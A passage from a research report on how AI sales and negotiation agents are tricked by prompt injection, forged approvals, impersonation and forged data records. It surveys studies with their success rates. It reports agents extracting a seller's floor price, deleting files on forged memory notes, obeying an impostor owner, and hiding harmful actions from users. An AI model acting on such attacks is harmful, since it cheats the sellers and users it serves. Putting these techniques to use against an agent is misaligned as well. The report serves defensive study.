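| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.065 | 0.039–0.107 |

GPT-4o did considerably better on this benchmark than GPT-5, which came out more than a year later. GPT-5 may have been more inclined to help, but we can't tell from the benchmark. All five models now have successors, so the table should be read as a record of older models.

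### What counted as success

The benchmark measures how often a model agrees to a request, which is a generous definition of success for the attacker. In the example that Zhang gave the judges for a score of 4, the agent agrees to the request but adds that it lacks the access to fulfil it. A dealer would not lose a car that way, though it might be left with an awkward written promise. A score of 5 was meant for an agent that did what the customer asked, but the agent had no tools and could only claim to have done it.

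The car dealer's system prompt tells the agent to sell one used Tesla Model 3 at a target price of $38,800, to be agreeable and to make every effort to secure the deal. It mentions goodwill exceptions within caps but doesn't state the caps or a floor price, so an agent that dropped to $35,000 would not have broken any stated limit. Attacks would probably succeed less often than Zhang found if the prompt stated a floor price, but how much less often is unknown.

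The prompts also differ between domains. The prompt for a general online store has rules against changing roles, executing encoded instructions and creating discounts. The airline's prompt has no such rules and includes instructions to be agreeable and reassuring. Some of the gap between airlines and the other domains may therefore come from how Zhang wrote the prompts and scripts rather than from anything about airlines.

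Every scenario included an attack, so the results don't show how often the agent would have granted the same thing to a customer who asked politely. This gap matters because Anthropic's shop agent gave discounts to people who did little more than ask. If the airline agent would have waived half of those fees for anyone, the tricks in the scripts explain fewer of the waivers.

The scoring is also open to doubt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 graded replies from their own models and from the others. Claude also refused to score some of the obfuscated scripts, apparently because they looked harmful. Zhang says in one place that the missing scores were filled in by hand, and in another that those rows were left out of the analysis. However, the two judges' results for the families were close. For splitting, the estimate was 0.254 with GPT-5 as judge and 0.271 with Claude.

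These success rates are per message, and a customer can send as many messages as she likes, so they understate her chance of succeeding eventually. If each attempt had a 15% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.85¹⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 80%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one script will often refuse similar ones, so 80% is too high. But opening a new chat is easy, and a customer who wants $3,000 off a car may well try ten times.

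### An injection that asked for the floor price

Because a negotiation lasts for many turns, an attacker can also draw information out of the agent early on and use it later.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports on a contest at MIT in which this tactic did very well. The 278 participants wrote prompts for 451 agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. (An earlier draft gave 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations.) All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so only the prompts differed. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

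Pungas, chief information officer at the negotiation software company Pactum, wrote Inject+Voss, one of the agents that claimed the most value for itself. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent sent its opponent a message styled as a system instruction. The message asked the opponent to write out the offers it was prepared to make and falsely promised that the other side would not see the answer. After reading the answer, Inject+Voss met any worse offer with a stock question from the negotiation coach Chris Voss, asking how it could possibly accept.

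In the car sale, the customer's agent could use this trick to learn the $18,500 floor and then refuse to pay more. Every record would show a permitted price, so a seller who checks only for sales below the floor would not detect the trick.

Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, suggests that the trick worked because developers design language models to follow instructions, whereas a person would probably see that the request was improper. This is a fair account of GPT-4o-mini in early 2025, but it doesn't explain why some later models refuse, since developers design those to follow instructions too. The later models that refuse have evidently become better at working out whose instructions to follow.

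Inject+Voss succeeded, but its opponents' low satisfaction hurt its overall ranking in the contest. Vaccaro and colleagues put it in the bottom 12th percentile for opponent satisfaction (the bottom 4th in the earlier draft). The opponents were AI agents, which the researchers had rate their own experience. In a separate check, such ratings correlated moderately with people's (*r* = 0.576).

I doubt this would deter many customers. A person who buys one car has little reason to care whether the dealer's agent enjoyed the conversation. She has more reason to worry that the agent might walk away, and pushy agents did end more of their negotiations without a deal. But a seller's agent instructed to close sales may not walk away very often.

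Some of Pungas's other tricks needed no injection. He had his agent pretend to have lost the opponent's offers and ask for a reminder, which usually got him close to the opponent's limit. He also proposed steadily worse terms while adding absurd extras, such as bags of crisps and wedding invitations, to keep the conversation going. Telling opponents that they had already offered a better price didn't work, although an employee at Anthropic apparently got $200 out of the company's shop agent with a very similar lie. The lie may have been easier to detect in the contest, because a short negotiation fits in the model's input and the supposed offer plainly isn't there.

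The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned through its goals and walk-away points before negotiating. Its prompt also contained safeguards against opponents who tried to extract its strategy. Even with these safeguards, it ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, according to the earlier draft.

### Magentic Marketplace

Inject+Voss attacked through the conversation, whereas *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested injection through data, in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The researchers put dishonest text in some of the business descriptions that the customers' agents read.

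The study compared an honest description of a restaurant with five kinds of manipulation. Three were traditional: invented awards, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. The other two were prompt injections. The basic one imitated a system instruction to choose the restaurant regardless of the alternatives, and the stronger one announced an emergency and claimed that the rivals were closed or under investigation.

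Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although with the stronger injection the dishonest Mexican restaurant collected an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini's agents. The injections often diverted every payment from agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses that only claimed fake awards or large numbers of happy customers. In a follow-up, Microsoft Research describes the three vulnerable models as smaller and contrasts them with frontier models such as Sonnet 4.5.

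Qwen3-14B sent almost no money to either dishonest or honest businesses, because it could barely complete a purchase. It would rank among the safest models in the market if judged only by attack success rate.

GPT-4o's result is hard to reconcile with Zhang's table, where it was the second most resistant of five models. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including the attack's wording, how it reached the model and what counted as success. GPT-4o may have been reasonably good at refusing a customer's improper request but poor at ignoring an instruction inside a restaurant listing. If so, a seller can't use a model's score on one kind of injection to predict how it will handle the other.

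The victims in this market were buyers, so the results apply to a car dealer only by analogy. The closest case for a dealer is an agent that reads documents from the customer, such as the service history with a hidden line.

Favoring the first proposal was a more widespread problem than injection. Every model accepted the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so a restaurant could gain more by answering quickly than by attacking Sonnet 4.5.

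### What newer models do

Tests from 2026 suggest that a crude hidden instruction now usually fails against leading models. The exceptions are numerous enough to matter.

In one such test, a supplier's price spreadsheet contained extra columns, a fake disclosures sheet and cells that looked like system messages. The hidden text told the agent to report inflated prices for two competitors, declare this supplier the winner and keep quiet about it. Claude Sonnet 5, set to low effort, flagged the text as an injection and recommended a different supplier, according to ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026). This is a single example, but it is close to what a negotiating agent would face in a doctored document.

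Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns in which criminals had put instructions for AI agents on web pages. One used a fake software documentation page with instructions, hidden from human visitors, for agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative site.

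Zscaler tested its own agent against both campaigns, using 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made that mistake when it could compare the two sites. Sonnet 4.5 had been nearly immune in Microsoft's market, but here it had to decide whether a claim was true, and resisting commands doesn't help much with that. Zscaler sells security products and ran the tests itself, though the two campaigns were real.

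These tests used fixed texts, but a determined attacker changes the text after each failure. Competitions provide better evidence about that kind of attack. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a contest the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many of the attacks had little to do with the type of agent. For example, a false approval from a vice president, sent to an agent that handles expenses, followed the same pattern as a message that made a supply agent multiply an order by fifty.

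This finding and Zhang's finding of large differences between domains could both be right, because the same trick can work on both airlines and car dealers but work more often on airlines. An attack on somebody else's expense agent is therefore worth studying for a seller, even if nobody has yet tried it on a car dealer.

In a successful attack, an agent can also carry out a harmful action and then give its user a final reply with no sign of it, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition. Zhang's judges read only replies, so they could not have caught such an action, and neither could a manager who reads only the chat.

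Another 2026 test, an experiment from November that Search Engine Journal republished, had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shop for Christmas presents 6,156 times in total. Each time, the model chose among ten invented listings, one of which carried a note, hidden from people, telling AI agents to pick it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a fast and cheap model, picked that listing 14 times, or on about 2% of its trips. The other models never picked it, so the rate across all trips was 0.2%.

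The result is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks. The listing with the note had no other selling point, and the models usually chose the best-rated product. When none of the listings was a fake bargain, the one with 4.9 stars got 78% of purchases. Some models may have spotted the injection and refused to follow it, while others may simply have chosen by rating.

The fake bargain succeeded far more often than the hidden note. It was a listing with no instructions, only a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of the usual one. The models bought it 37% of the time when it was available. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 shopping trips. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, the top models from Google and OpenAI, bought it on 16% and 22% of their trips, and Claude Haiku bought it on 60%.

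The models were often rightly suspicious. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, but in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. The models could have asked the shopper before buying, but they asked only ten times across the 315 cases, and only about the size of the slippers.

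## Why would an agent accept a false claim that a lower price was approved?

A forged approval can work because the seller's own instructions allow a lower price in some cases, so an agent can accept the forged approval without disobeying the seller.

### A true rule and a false fact

In the car sale, the agent may sell at a price *p* if

*p* ≥ $18,500, or *p* ≥ $17,000 and the sales manager has approved *p*.

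The agent can check the numbers itself, but it has to rely on outside information to know whether the manager has approved the price. In the honest sale, that information came from an approval record in the dealer's system.

Suppose the customer offers $17,000 and the agent declines. She then falsely claims that the sales manager agreed to that price this morning. If the agent believes her, it can reason correctly from her claim that the condition is met and its instructions permit the sale. It calls the quote tool with a price of $17,000, and the dealer gets $1,500 less than the floor price.

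A false claim that a manager approved a lower price contains no command for the model, which makes it harder to deal with than an instruction to drop the floor price. Customers have no good reason to give that instruction, so developers can train a model to always refuse it. But customers do sometimes speak to the manager, and one who had really been promised a lower price would write the same message. An agent that refused her would be breaking the manager's promise.

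A forgery takes more knowledge than an override because the customer has to know or guess who can approve a lower price and what that person's limit is. The agent may well tell her some of this if it explains that any price below the floor needs the manager's permission.

### Five forms of forged approval

In the simplest forgery, the customer just writes that the manager approved $17,000. The agent can check that the price is within the manager's limit and, if the dealer gave it a staff list, that the person she names works there. It can also look for an approval record if it has a tool for that. But it can't tell from the chat whether she spoke to the manager. A missing record doesn't prove her claim false, because managers sometimes approve prices by phone and forget to record them.

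A customer can also claim that the agent or a human colleague made an earlier promise. If the promise supposedly came earlier in the same chat, the agent can reread the chat and see that it isn't there. If it supposedly came last week, as in the lie that worked on Anthropic's shop agent, the agent depends on whatever history the dealer stored.

A pasted email adds a name, a date and a plausible tone, but it is still text in the customer's message, and nothing proves where it came from. The agent can check that the date makes sense, that the email is about this car and that the manager's name is spelled correctly. A customer could pass all these checks by taking a genuine email approving $18,000 and changing one digit. A forwarded email also comes with a sender's name and address, but a customer can fake those too.

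An official-looking document, such as a PDF with the dealer's letterhead and the manager's signature, gives the agent more details to check. The agent may notice an outdated logo or a total that doesn't add up, and if the document has a reference number, it can search for it in the dealer's system. But it can't tell from the page who made the file, and anyone who has received an invoice from the dealer has a copy of the letterhead. Noticing the forgery may not be enough. The agents running the Wall Street Journal's vending machine called the board minutes fabricated but later gave in.

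A false claim is hardest to detect when it is in the agent's own memory. Many agents save notes from one conversation and read them at the start of the next. Suppose the customer falsely claims on Monday that the manager approved a price of $17,000. The agent refuses, but writes in its summary of the chat that the customer has approval for that price. On Tuesday, the agent reads this in its own notes. It can check the date and compare the note with others, but if the software saved only the text, nothing in the note shows that the claim came from the customer.

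The five forms are ordered by how much an agent can discover by reading, not by how often they succeed. Nobody seems to have tried all five on the same agent, and a more official-looking message can sometimes be less effective.

### A forged record in 45 models

The broadest test of a false note in memory involved deleting files rather than cutting prices. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave an agent a tool that deletes all files. The agent's memory held a genuine instruction to preserve a project directory and a forged one, supposedly from a higher authority, to carry out the deletion. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion.

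Leong tried one fixed version of the forged record on 46 endpoints (models as a provider serves them under a given name). One endpoint returned only errors, and the other 45 each received the record at least 150 times. An attack counted as successful if the model issued the actual tool call. The files were simulated.

The results were mostly all or nothing:

| Vendor | Models measured | Deleted in 98–100% of trials | Deleted in 9–77% | Never deleted |
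|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Google | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Newer models from the same vendor usually resisted better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 deleted the files every time, while the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 0% to 10% of trials. GPT-5.4 was an exception and deleted them in every trial. DeepSeek's 0% deletion rate is little evidence of resistance, because the model made no tool calls in any condition.

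When the record contained a deletion order that claimed no special authority, GPT-4.1-nano still deleted the directory in 82% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62% and GPT-5.1 in 36%, even though the record also contained an instruction to preserve it. All three reached 100% with the forged authority, so it added only 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano. A seller whose agent behaved like this would have a problem even with customers who asked for a lower price without claiming it was approved.

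Anthropic's models did not delete anything in over 2,400 trials in which someone openly claimed authority. In a separate check on two models, increasingly strong claims of rank also failed to cause a deletion in all 300 trials. But Leong later found one message that got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out the deletion in 69% of trials by making the order look like routine work.

Another test casts more doubt on what the zeros mean. Leong replaced the forged record with a casual deletion request from a colleague, who claimed no rank and said the directory held only old scratch files. All ten models tested complied at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in all 150 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71, though neither had ever obeyed the forged record. This test had no record telling the agent to preserve anything, so complying broke no rule. Still, the two models' earlier resistance may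 have been a reaction to a suspicious-looking claim of authority, and a customer can make a claim that doesn't look suspicious.

GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. It never obeyed the record that emphatically claimed authority, but it carried out the deletion in 81% of trials after a calm notice that the work had been approved through the normal channels. A routine request that didn't mention approval worked in 84% of trials, so the false approval was unnecessary.

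### When the rules say no

The casual request succeeded when nothing prohibited it, but in a price negotiation the dealer has set a minimum price. One of Leong's smaller experiments comes closer to that situation. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access and said it could not delete files, and the user explicitly asked for a deletion. Only the record in the agent's memory differed between conditions.

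The models attempted the deletion in 53 of 150 trials when the record contained a claim that the agent's permissions had temporarily been raised. They never attempted it when a record of equal length contained an operational reason for the deletion instead, when the record contained a ban on the deletion, or when there was no record.

In the car sale, worn tyres are a reason to lower the price, and the manager's approval is permission to do so. These results suggest that an agent that refuses to go below its minimum price, however many good reasons it hears, might still do so if it is falsely told that it has permission. However, GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 deletions, one in every trial. GPT-5.1 made three in 50 trials, and GPT-5.5 made none. The results are good evidence that some models have this weakness, but not that most current models do.

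The near-perfect success rates in the larger test also depend on one particularly effective message, which named the directory to delete. Leong tried 50 other wordings on 29 models under the same permissive system prompt. Their average success rate was 1.2% counting only calls that named the protected directory, 12.9% when also counting calls to delete a folder containing it, and 20.2% counting any deletion. Leong chose the first definition of success before collecting the data and the second afterwards. The second seems more sensible for a dealer, since deleting the parent folder would also destroy the protected files.

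The rates also shifted with the system prompt. For example, o4-mini obeyed the original forged record in 96% of trials when the prompt allowed deletion, and in 40.5% when deletion was banned and the prompt and user request were also different. A dealer that wants its agent to honour real approvals can't get the full benefit of a flat ban, because the rules must keep an exception for those approvals.

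These results come from particular models tested at particular times. GPT-5.4 obeyed the forged record every time in July 2026 but never in a somewhat different test on 19 August.

### A quiz as proof of identity

A customer can pretend to be the manager instead of forging the manager's approval. The agent may not accept her word alone, but she can then invite it to test whether she is the manager.

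*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 responded when a user claimed to have helped develop the model and asked it to verify this. All five rejected the claim on its own, and the four tested through hosted chat services replied explicitly that a conversation could not establish who the user was.

The researchers then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but added that good answers could show knowledge but not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer. Qwen also welcomed the user back and offered help with the codebase.

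The answers combined public information about the models with detailed engineering explanations. Mistral asked for some secrets, such as an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation metrics. But it had no list of correct answers, so it could judge only whether an answer sounded like something a developer would say. Harder questions would not have helped, because Mistral would still have been comparing the answers with its own guesses.

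A dealer's agent could make the same mistake. If a customer claimed to be the sales manager and offered to prove it, the agent might ask how long the car had been on the lot, who runs the service department and what the dealer usually pays for trade-ins. The customer could find much of this on the dealer's website or by asking in an earlier chat.

Abbas and Xu distinguish this false authentication from actually gaining permissions. When they asked Qwen and Mistral whether developer status changed what the user could access, both said it did not. Llama started claiming to see hidden details of the system it was running on, but some didn't match the researchers' computer, so it had apparently made them up. It still refused to reveal server names, passwords for other software and similar secrets.

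The distinction is important, but there is little evidence for it. The Qwen and Mistral evidence consists of the models' descriptions of their own behaviour, and an ordinary chat assistant has few developer powers to grant. The paper also reports only one outcome for each assistant and no success rates.

A dealer's agent might not separate identity from permission so clearly. If the agent decides for itself whether it is talking to the manager, and the quote tool accepts any price it enters, the customer only has to convince the agent that she is the manager. If the quote tool requires an approval record, she won't get the car for $17,000 even if the agent believes her. Abbas and Xu likewise warn that the false verdict becomes dangerous when an application copies it into memory, a tool call or an access decision, although they did not observe this.

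### Authority and persuasion

Older models readily acted on false claims of approval in *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests groups of four AI agents working together in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. For the impersonation attack, the researchers wrote 50 user requests for harmful actions, each with a statement that someone in authority had asked for or approved the action. They counted an attack as successful if an agent called the harmful tool.

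The tests covered ten models in three arrangements built with AutoGen, Microsoft's software for connecting agents. On average, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases when each agent chose which agent to pass the work to, and in about 80% when the agents took fixed turns. Having a lead agent assign the work barely helped, as the attack still succeeded in 78% of cases on average.

The rates ranged from 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 98% for GPT-4o-mini, both when the models took fixed turns. All ten models are now old, so a seller shouldn't expect similar rates from a current one.

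Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the attack's success largely to agents giving priority to apparent authorities. They may be right, but the benchmark doesn't include the same harmful requests without the claim of authority. Direct injection, which makes no such claim, reached 81% when a lead agent assigned the work, so many of these agents may have done what the user asked without the claim.

In experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reported in *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for things it was supposed to refuse. It complied 72.0% of the time when the request used a classic persuasion technique and 33.3% of the time in the controls. The techniques included authority, commitment (getting agreement to something first and building on it) and unity (appealing to a shared identity).

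GeekWire reports that one version appealed to authority by saying that Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, had promised the model would help. This closely resembles an unsupported claim of approval. Ng had no power over GPT-4o-mini's rules, but mentioning his name was highly effective. An appeal to commitment is similar to claiming an earlier promise, except that the model has actually agreed to something.

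The Wharton group now calls that study preliminary. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations with three newer models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and found that persuasion still raised compliance. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, singles out appeals to authority and social proof (telling the model that others have already complied).

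Both studies measured whether a model would answer an objectionable request, not whether it would use a tool or change a price. They do show that a social cue can change a model's answer even when it gives the model no new way to verify the request. An agent that becomes more accommodating when it sees the manager's name has the same weakness.

In another part of TAMAS, one agent took no harmful action itself but tried to persuade the others to take one. This failed with every model, in every domain and arrangement. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that agents may be fairly robust to persuasion alone. But the persuader was a fellow agent, whereas at Wharton it was the user, whose requests a model is supposed to help with. That difference could explain the conflicting results, though neither group tested it.

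### What the experiments can explain

Leong's study no longer supports one possible explanation, that models recognise the forgery and go ahead anyway. The first version, from August 2026, reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected fabricated authority in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. The October revision withdraws this reading because the software had counted a response as detection if it contained certain phrases, even in a sentence saying there was no sign of fabrication.

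Leong repeated the test and had two other models read the 150 responses. These judges never agreed that a response had treated the claim as fabricated. GPT-4.1-mini had considered the record, found it plausible and deleted the files. In a larger test of ten models, both judges found doubt in only 25 of the 509 responses that ended in deletion. When a false approval succeeds, the agent doesn't usually seem to have voiced suspicion first, though this does happen. Kavathekar and colleagues describe an agent that called a request to delete all quiz records potentially malicious, then carried it out.

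**Training to be helpful** is a more plausible explanation. Developers reward models for doing what people ask, and granting a supposedly approved discount is an easy way to do that. This would also explain why every model carried out the casual deletion request at least sometimes, even though the request claimed no authority. Anthropic gave the same explanation for its shop agent's generosity.

Helpfulness doesn't explain everything, though. Under the read-only rule, giving a reason for the deletion didn't work but claiming permission did, at least on GPT-4.1-mini. A tendency to please the user could by itself have led the model to comply in both cases. None of the experiments compared versions of one model with more and less training in helpfulness, so their results can be consistent or inconsistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

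**Lack of access to the truth** describes the agent's position more than it offers a theory. Suppose 1,000 customers use the dealer's chat, and ten of them have real approval for a lower price and mention it. If 1% of the other 990 lie about having approval, that adds about ten false claims. An agent that can only read the messages will misjudge about half of the claims whether it believes all of them or none. It might do better by spotting clumsy forgeries, but not if the liars copy what the honest customers write.

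This explains why an agent can't always answer correctly, but not why it accepts a false claim. Claude and ChatGPT declined to confirm the user's identity, though they had no more access to it than Qwen and Mistral did. An agent can refuse when it is uncertain, but it can also be too suspicious. When Leong told models to look for forged authority before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also expressed suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. A dealer's agent that did this would turn away customers with genuine approvals.

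None of these experiments ran the obvious test, which is to give the same agent the same false approval with and without access to the real records. Zscaler's test with the fake DeBank site came closest, since no model fell for the fake site when it could compare it with the real one. That result supports giving agents something to check claims against, although a website is not an approval record, and an agent may not check unless required to.

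**Long conversations** are the possible cause with the weakest evidence. Anthropic and Andon Labs blamed a full context window for the trouble at the Wall Street Journal, and the three assistants that believed someone falsely claiming to be a developer did so only after several messages. But those messages included the quiz, which may have persuaded the assistants regardless of the conversation's length.

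Leong also tested 37 models on prepared conversations with several turns. The average success rate was 45%, compared with 12.9% for the 50 varied wordings in a single request. The two tests used different attacks and sets of models, so Leong warns against attributing the gap to conversation length. Anthropic's models again never carried out the attack in over 14,600 responses, although a platform filter stopped 255 of those before the model could answer.

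A proper test would put the same false approval at the start of one conversation and after weeks of haggling in another, with everything else the same.

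## How can the sender or the record of an approval be faked?

A careful agent verifies a customer's claim of approval by checking who sent the message or what the seller's own system has recorded. But the model receives the sender's name and the lookup result as text, often right next to text that the customer wrote. A customer can therefore change the name she appears under, or write something that the model mistakes for a record.

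### A borrowed name in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break six AI agents. The agents had email accounts, memory files and their own virtual machines, and people mostly talked to them on Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5, and its owner was named Chris.

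A researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord users can change their display names freely, but each account keeps a fixed ID. Ash noticed that the ID was the same as before and refused again.

The researcher, still using the false name, then opened a private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed the researcher's orders to begin preparing to shut down and to delete the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of people. The researcher also renamed the agent and changed who had administrative access to it.

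The account ID was the same in both channels, but in the second one Ash had nothing to compare it with. The first channel's history, which linked that ID to someone other than Chris and included Ash's suspicions, did not carry over. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's standing instructions as well as his name, so Ash apparently had only the name to go on.

A dealer's agent could fail in the same way. If it catches a customer posing as the sales manager in the website chat, the customer can try again by text message, where the agent may have no memory of the first attempt.

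The case doesn't give a success rate. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one found the gap. The gap stayed open. After the two weeks, another researcher posed as Chris in the same way and got Ash to email a false accusation to its contacts.

Moving an identity check out of the model and into ordinary code also helps little if the code compares a field that the attacker can edit. The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat services and tools. According to NVD (2026), the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, versions of OpenClaw before 2026.5.7 checked Discord users against a list of permitted people by display name instead of ID. GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) describes the same flaw in OpenClaw's list for Slack.

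Two other agents in the experiment, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and did better, but partly by luck. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. They then messaged Andy's Discord account and took the reply that it was still him as confirmation, but an impostor in control of the account would have sent the same reply.

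### A second email that nobody sent

The researcher who posed as Chris had to change a name in Discord. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can instead fake the sender from inside the message.

When an agent checks a mailbox, its tool returns each email as a record with fields for the sender, subject and body. Many tools use JSON, a format that puts names and text values in quotation marks and each record in curly braces. The mail service fills in the sender field, but whoever wrote the email controls the body. The model relies on the punctuation between fields, known as delimiters, to tell these two fields apart.

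The attacker writes an email body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with somebody else as the sender. The model may then treat the text as two emails, the second from a person who never wrote it, even though an ordinary program still parses it as one.

Choi and colleagues contrast this with instruction injection, in which the planted text gives the agent orders. They write the model as a function *LLM*(*I*, *D*), where *I* is the agent's instructions and *D* is the data it has collected. The data has two parts. *D*ₜ is trusted data, which the agent or its tools generate, such as the sender of an email. *D*ᵤ is untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the body. *D*ₐ is the attacker's text, and the sign ‖ means that the text after it sits inside whatever comes before it. A successful instruction injection is then

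*LLM*(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ‖ *D*ₐ)) ≈ *LLM*(*I* ‖ *D*ₐ, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ))

The left side is what actually happened: the attacker's text arrived in untrusted data. The sign ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same as it would be on the right side, where the text is part of the instructions. For agent data injection the formula is

*LLM*(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ‖ *D*ₐ)) ≈ *LLM*(*I*, (*D*ₜ ‖ *D*ₐ, *D*ᵤ))

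The left side is unchanged. On the right, the attacker's text is now in the trusted data, while the instructions are untouched. The agent keeps doing its assigned job, but with false information.

### Why escaping the punctuation isn't enough

Programmers have dealt with a similar attack on databases for decades. The standard remedy is escaping, which usually means putting a backslash before each quotation mark in a user's text so that the program reads the mark as an ordinary character. This works because the program follows exact rules about what counts as a delimiter.

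A language model has no such rules. It responds to the general look of the text, so imitation punctuation can work even when it is wrong. On GPT-5.2, forged JSON records succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks, and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. Whether the forged record was complete mattered more. Across six models, complete records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that didn't form a valid record.

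Choi and colleagues also tried removing anything that resembled a delimiter from the untrusted text. This cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3.0% or less, but the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because links and file paths use the same characters. Customers do email car dealers links to cheaper cars, but they rarely send file paths, so a dealer might tolerate the loss of accuracy better than an office would.

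Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer a likely explanation for why imitation works. They placed identical passages of web text between the markers for different sources, including the markers for the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the markers around a passage from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on that activity.

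When Ye and colleagues placed users' messages between the markers for tool results, a classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the messages came from a user, because the style of the text outweighed its label. Merely stating that a text came from the user also shifted the model's internal activity toward that of user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the classifier rated the planted command least likely to be from a user, and 70% when it rated the command most likely to be.

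They also forged the model's own reasoning. The attacker's message included a passage that imitated the private notes a model writes before answering and justified granting a harmful request. This worked about 60% of the time on six OpenAI models, and absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A negotiating agent might similarly mistake a customer's text for its own earlier conclusion that the manager had approved the price.

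Ye and colleagues ran the classifier tests on only four models, all of modest size, and the markers they studied separate speakers, not emails in a mailbox. A model could plausibly treat a forged JSON record the same way, but they did not test that.

Crude imitations can also fail. In the Discord experiment, a researcher sent an agent fake configuration commands and tags claiming administrator powers, in more than 14 variations. The agent rejected them all, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". But the researcher was asking for things like instructions for hotwiring a car, which the agent could refuse no matter who asked. It couldn't refuse to sell a used car for $17,000 on the same grounds, because the sale isn't obviously harmful.

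### Six models and eight set-ups

Choi and colleagues first tested the models without tools. They gave each model a set of records and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

On JSON, the rates ran from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates were higher on web-page data, where the attacker added a fake button that reused the number of a real one. This worked 33.3% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 60.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.3% on Gemini 3 Flash, and every time on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Web agents don't escape this kind of text, so the attacker could use the real delimiters. All six models now have successors, so current rates may differ.

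The second test used a full agent running on GPT-5.2, which did office, banking and travel tasks in a simulation. Choi and colleagues attacked it with 935 instruction injections and 108 data injections, first without any added defence and then with each of eight set-ups. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of attempts throughout. The results for data injection were very different:

| Defence | What it does | Data injection succeeded |
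|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for planted orders in incoming text | 50.0% |
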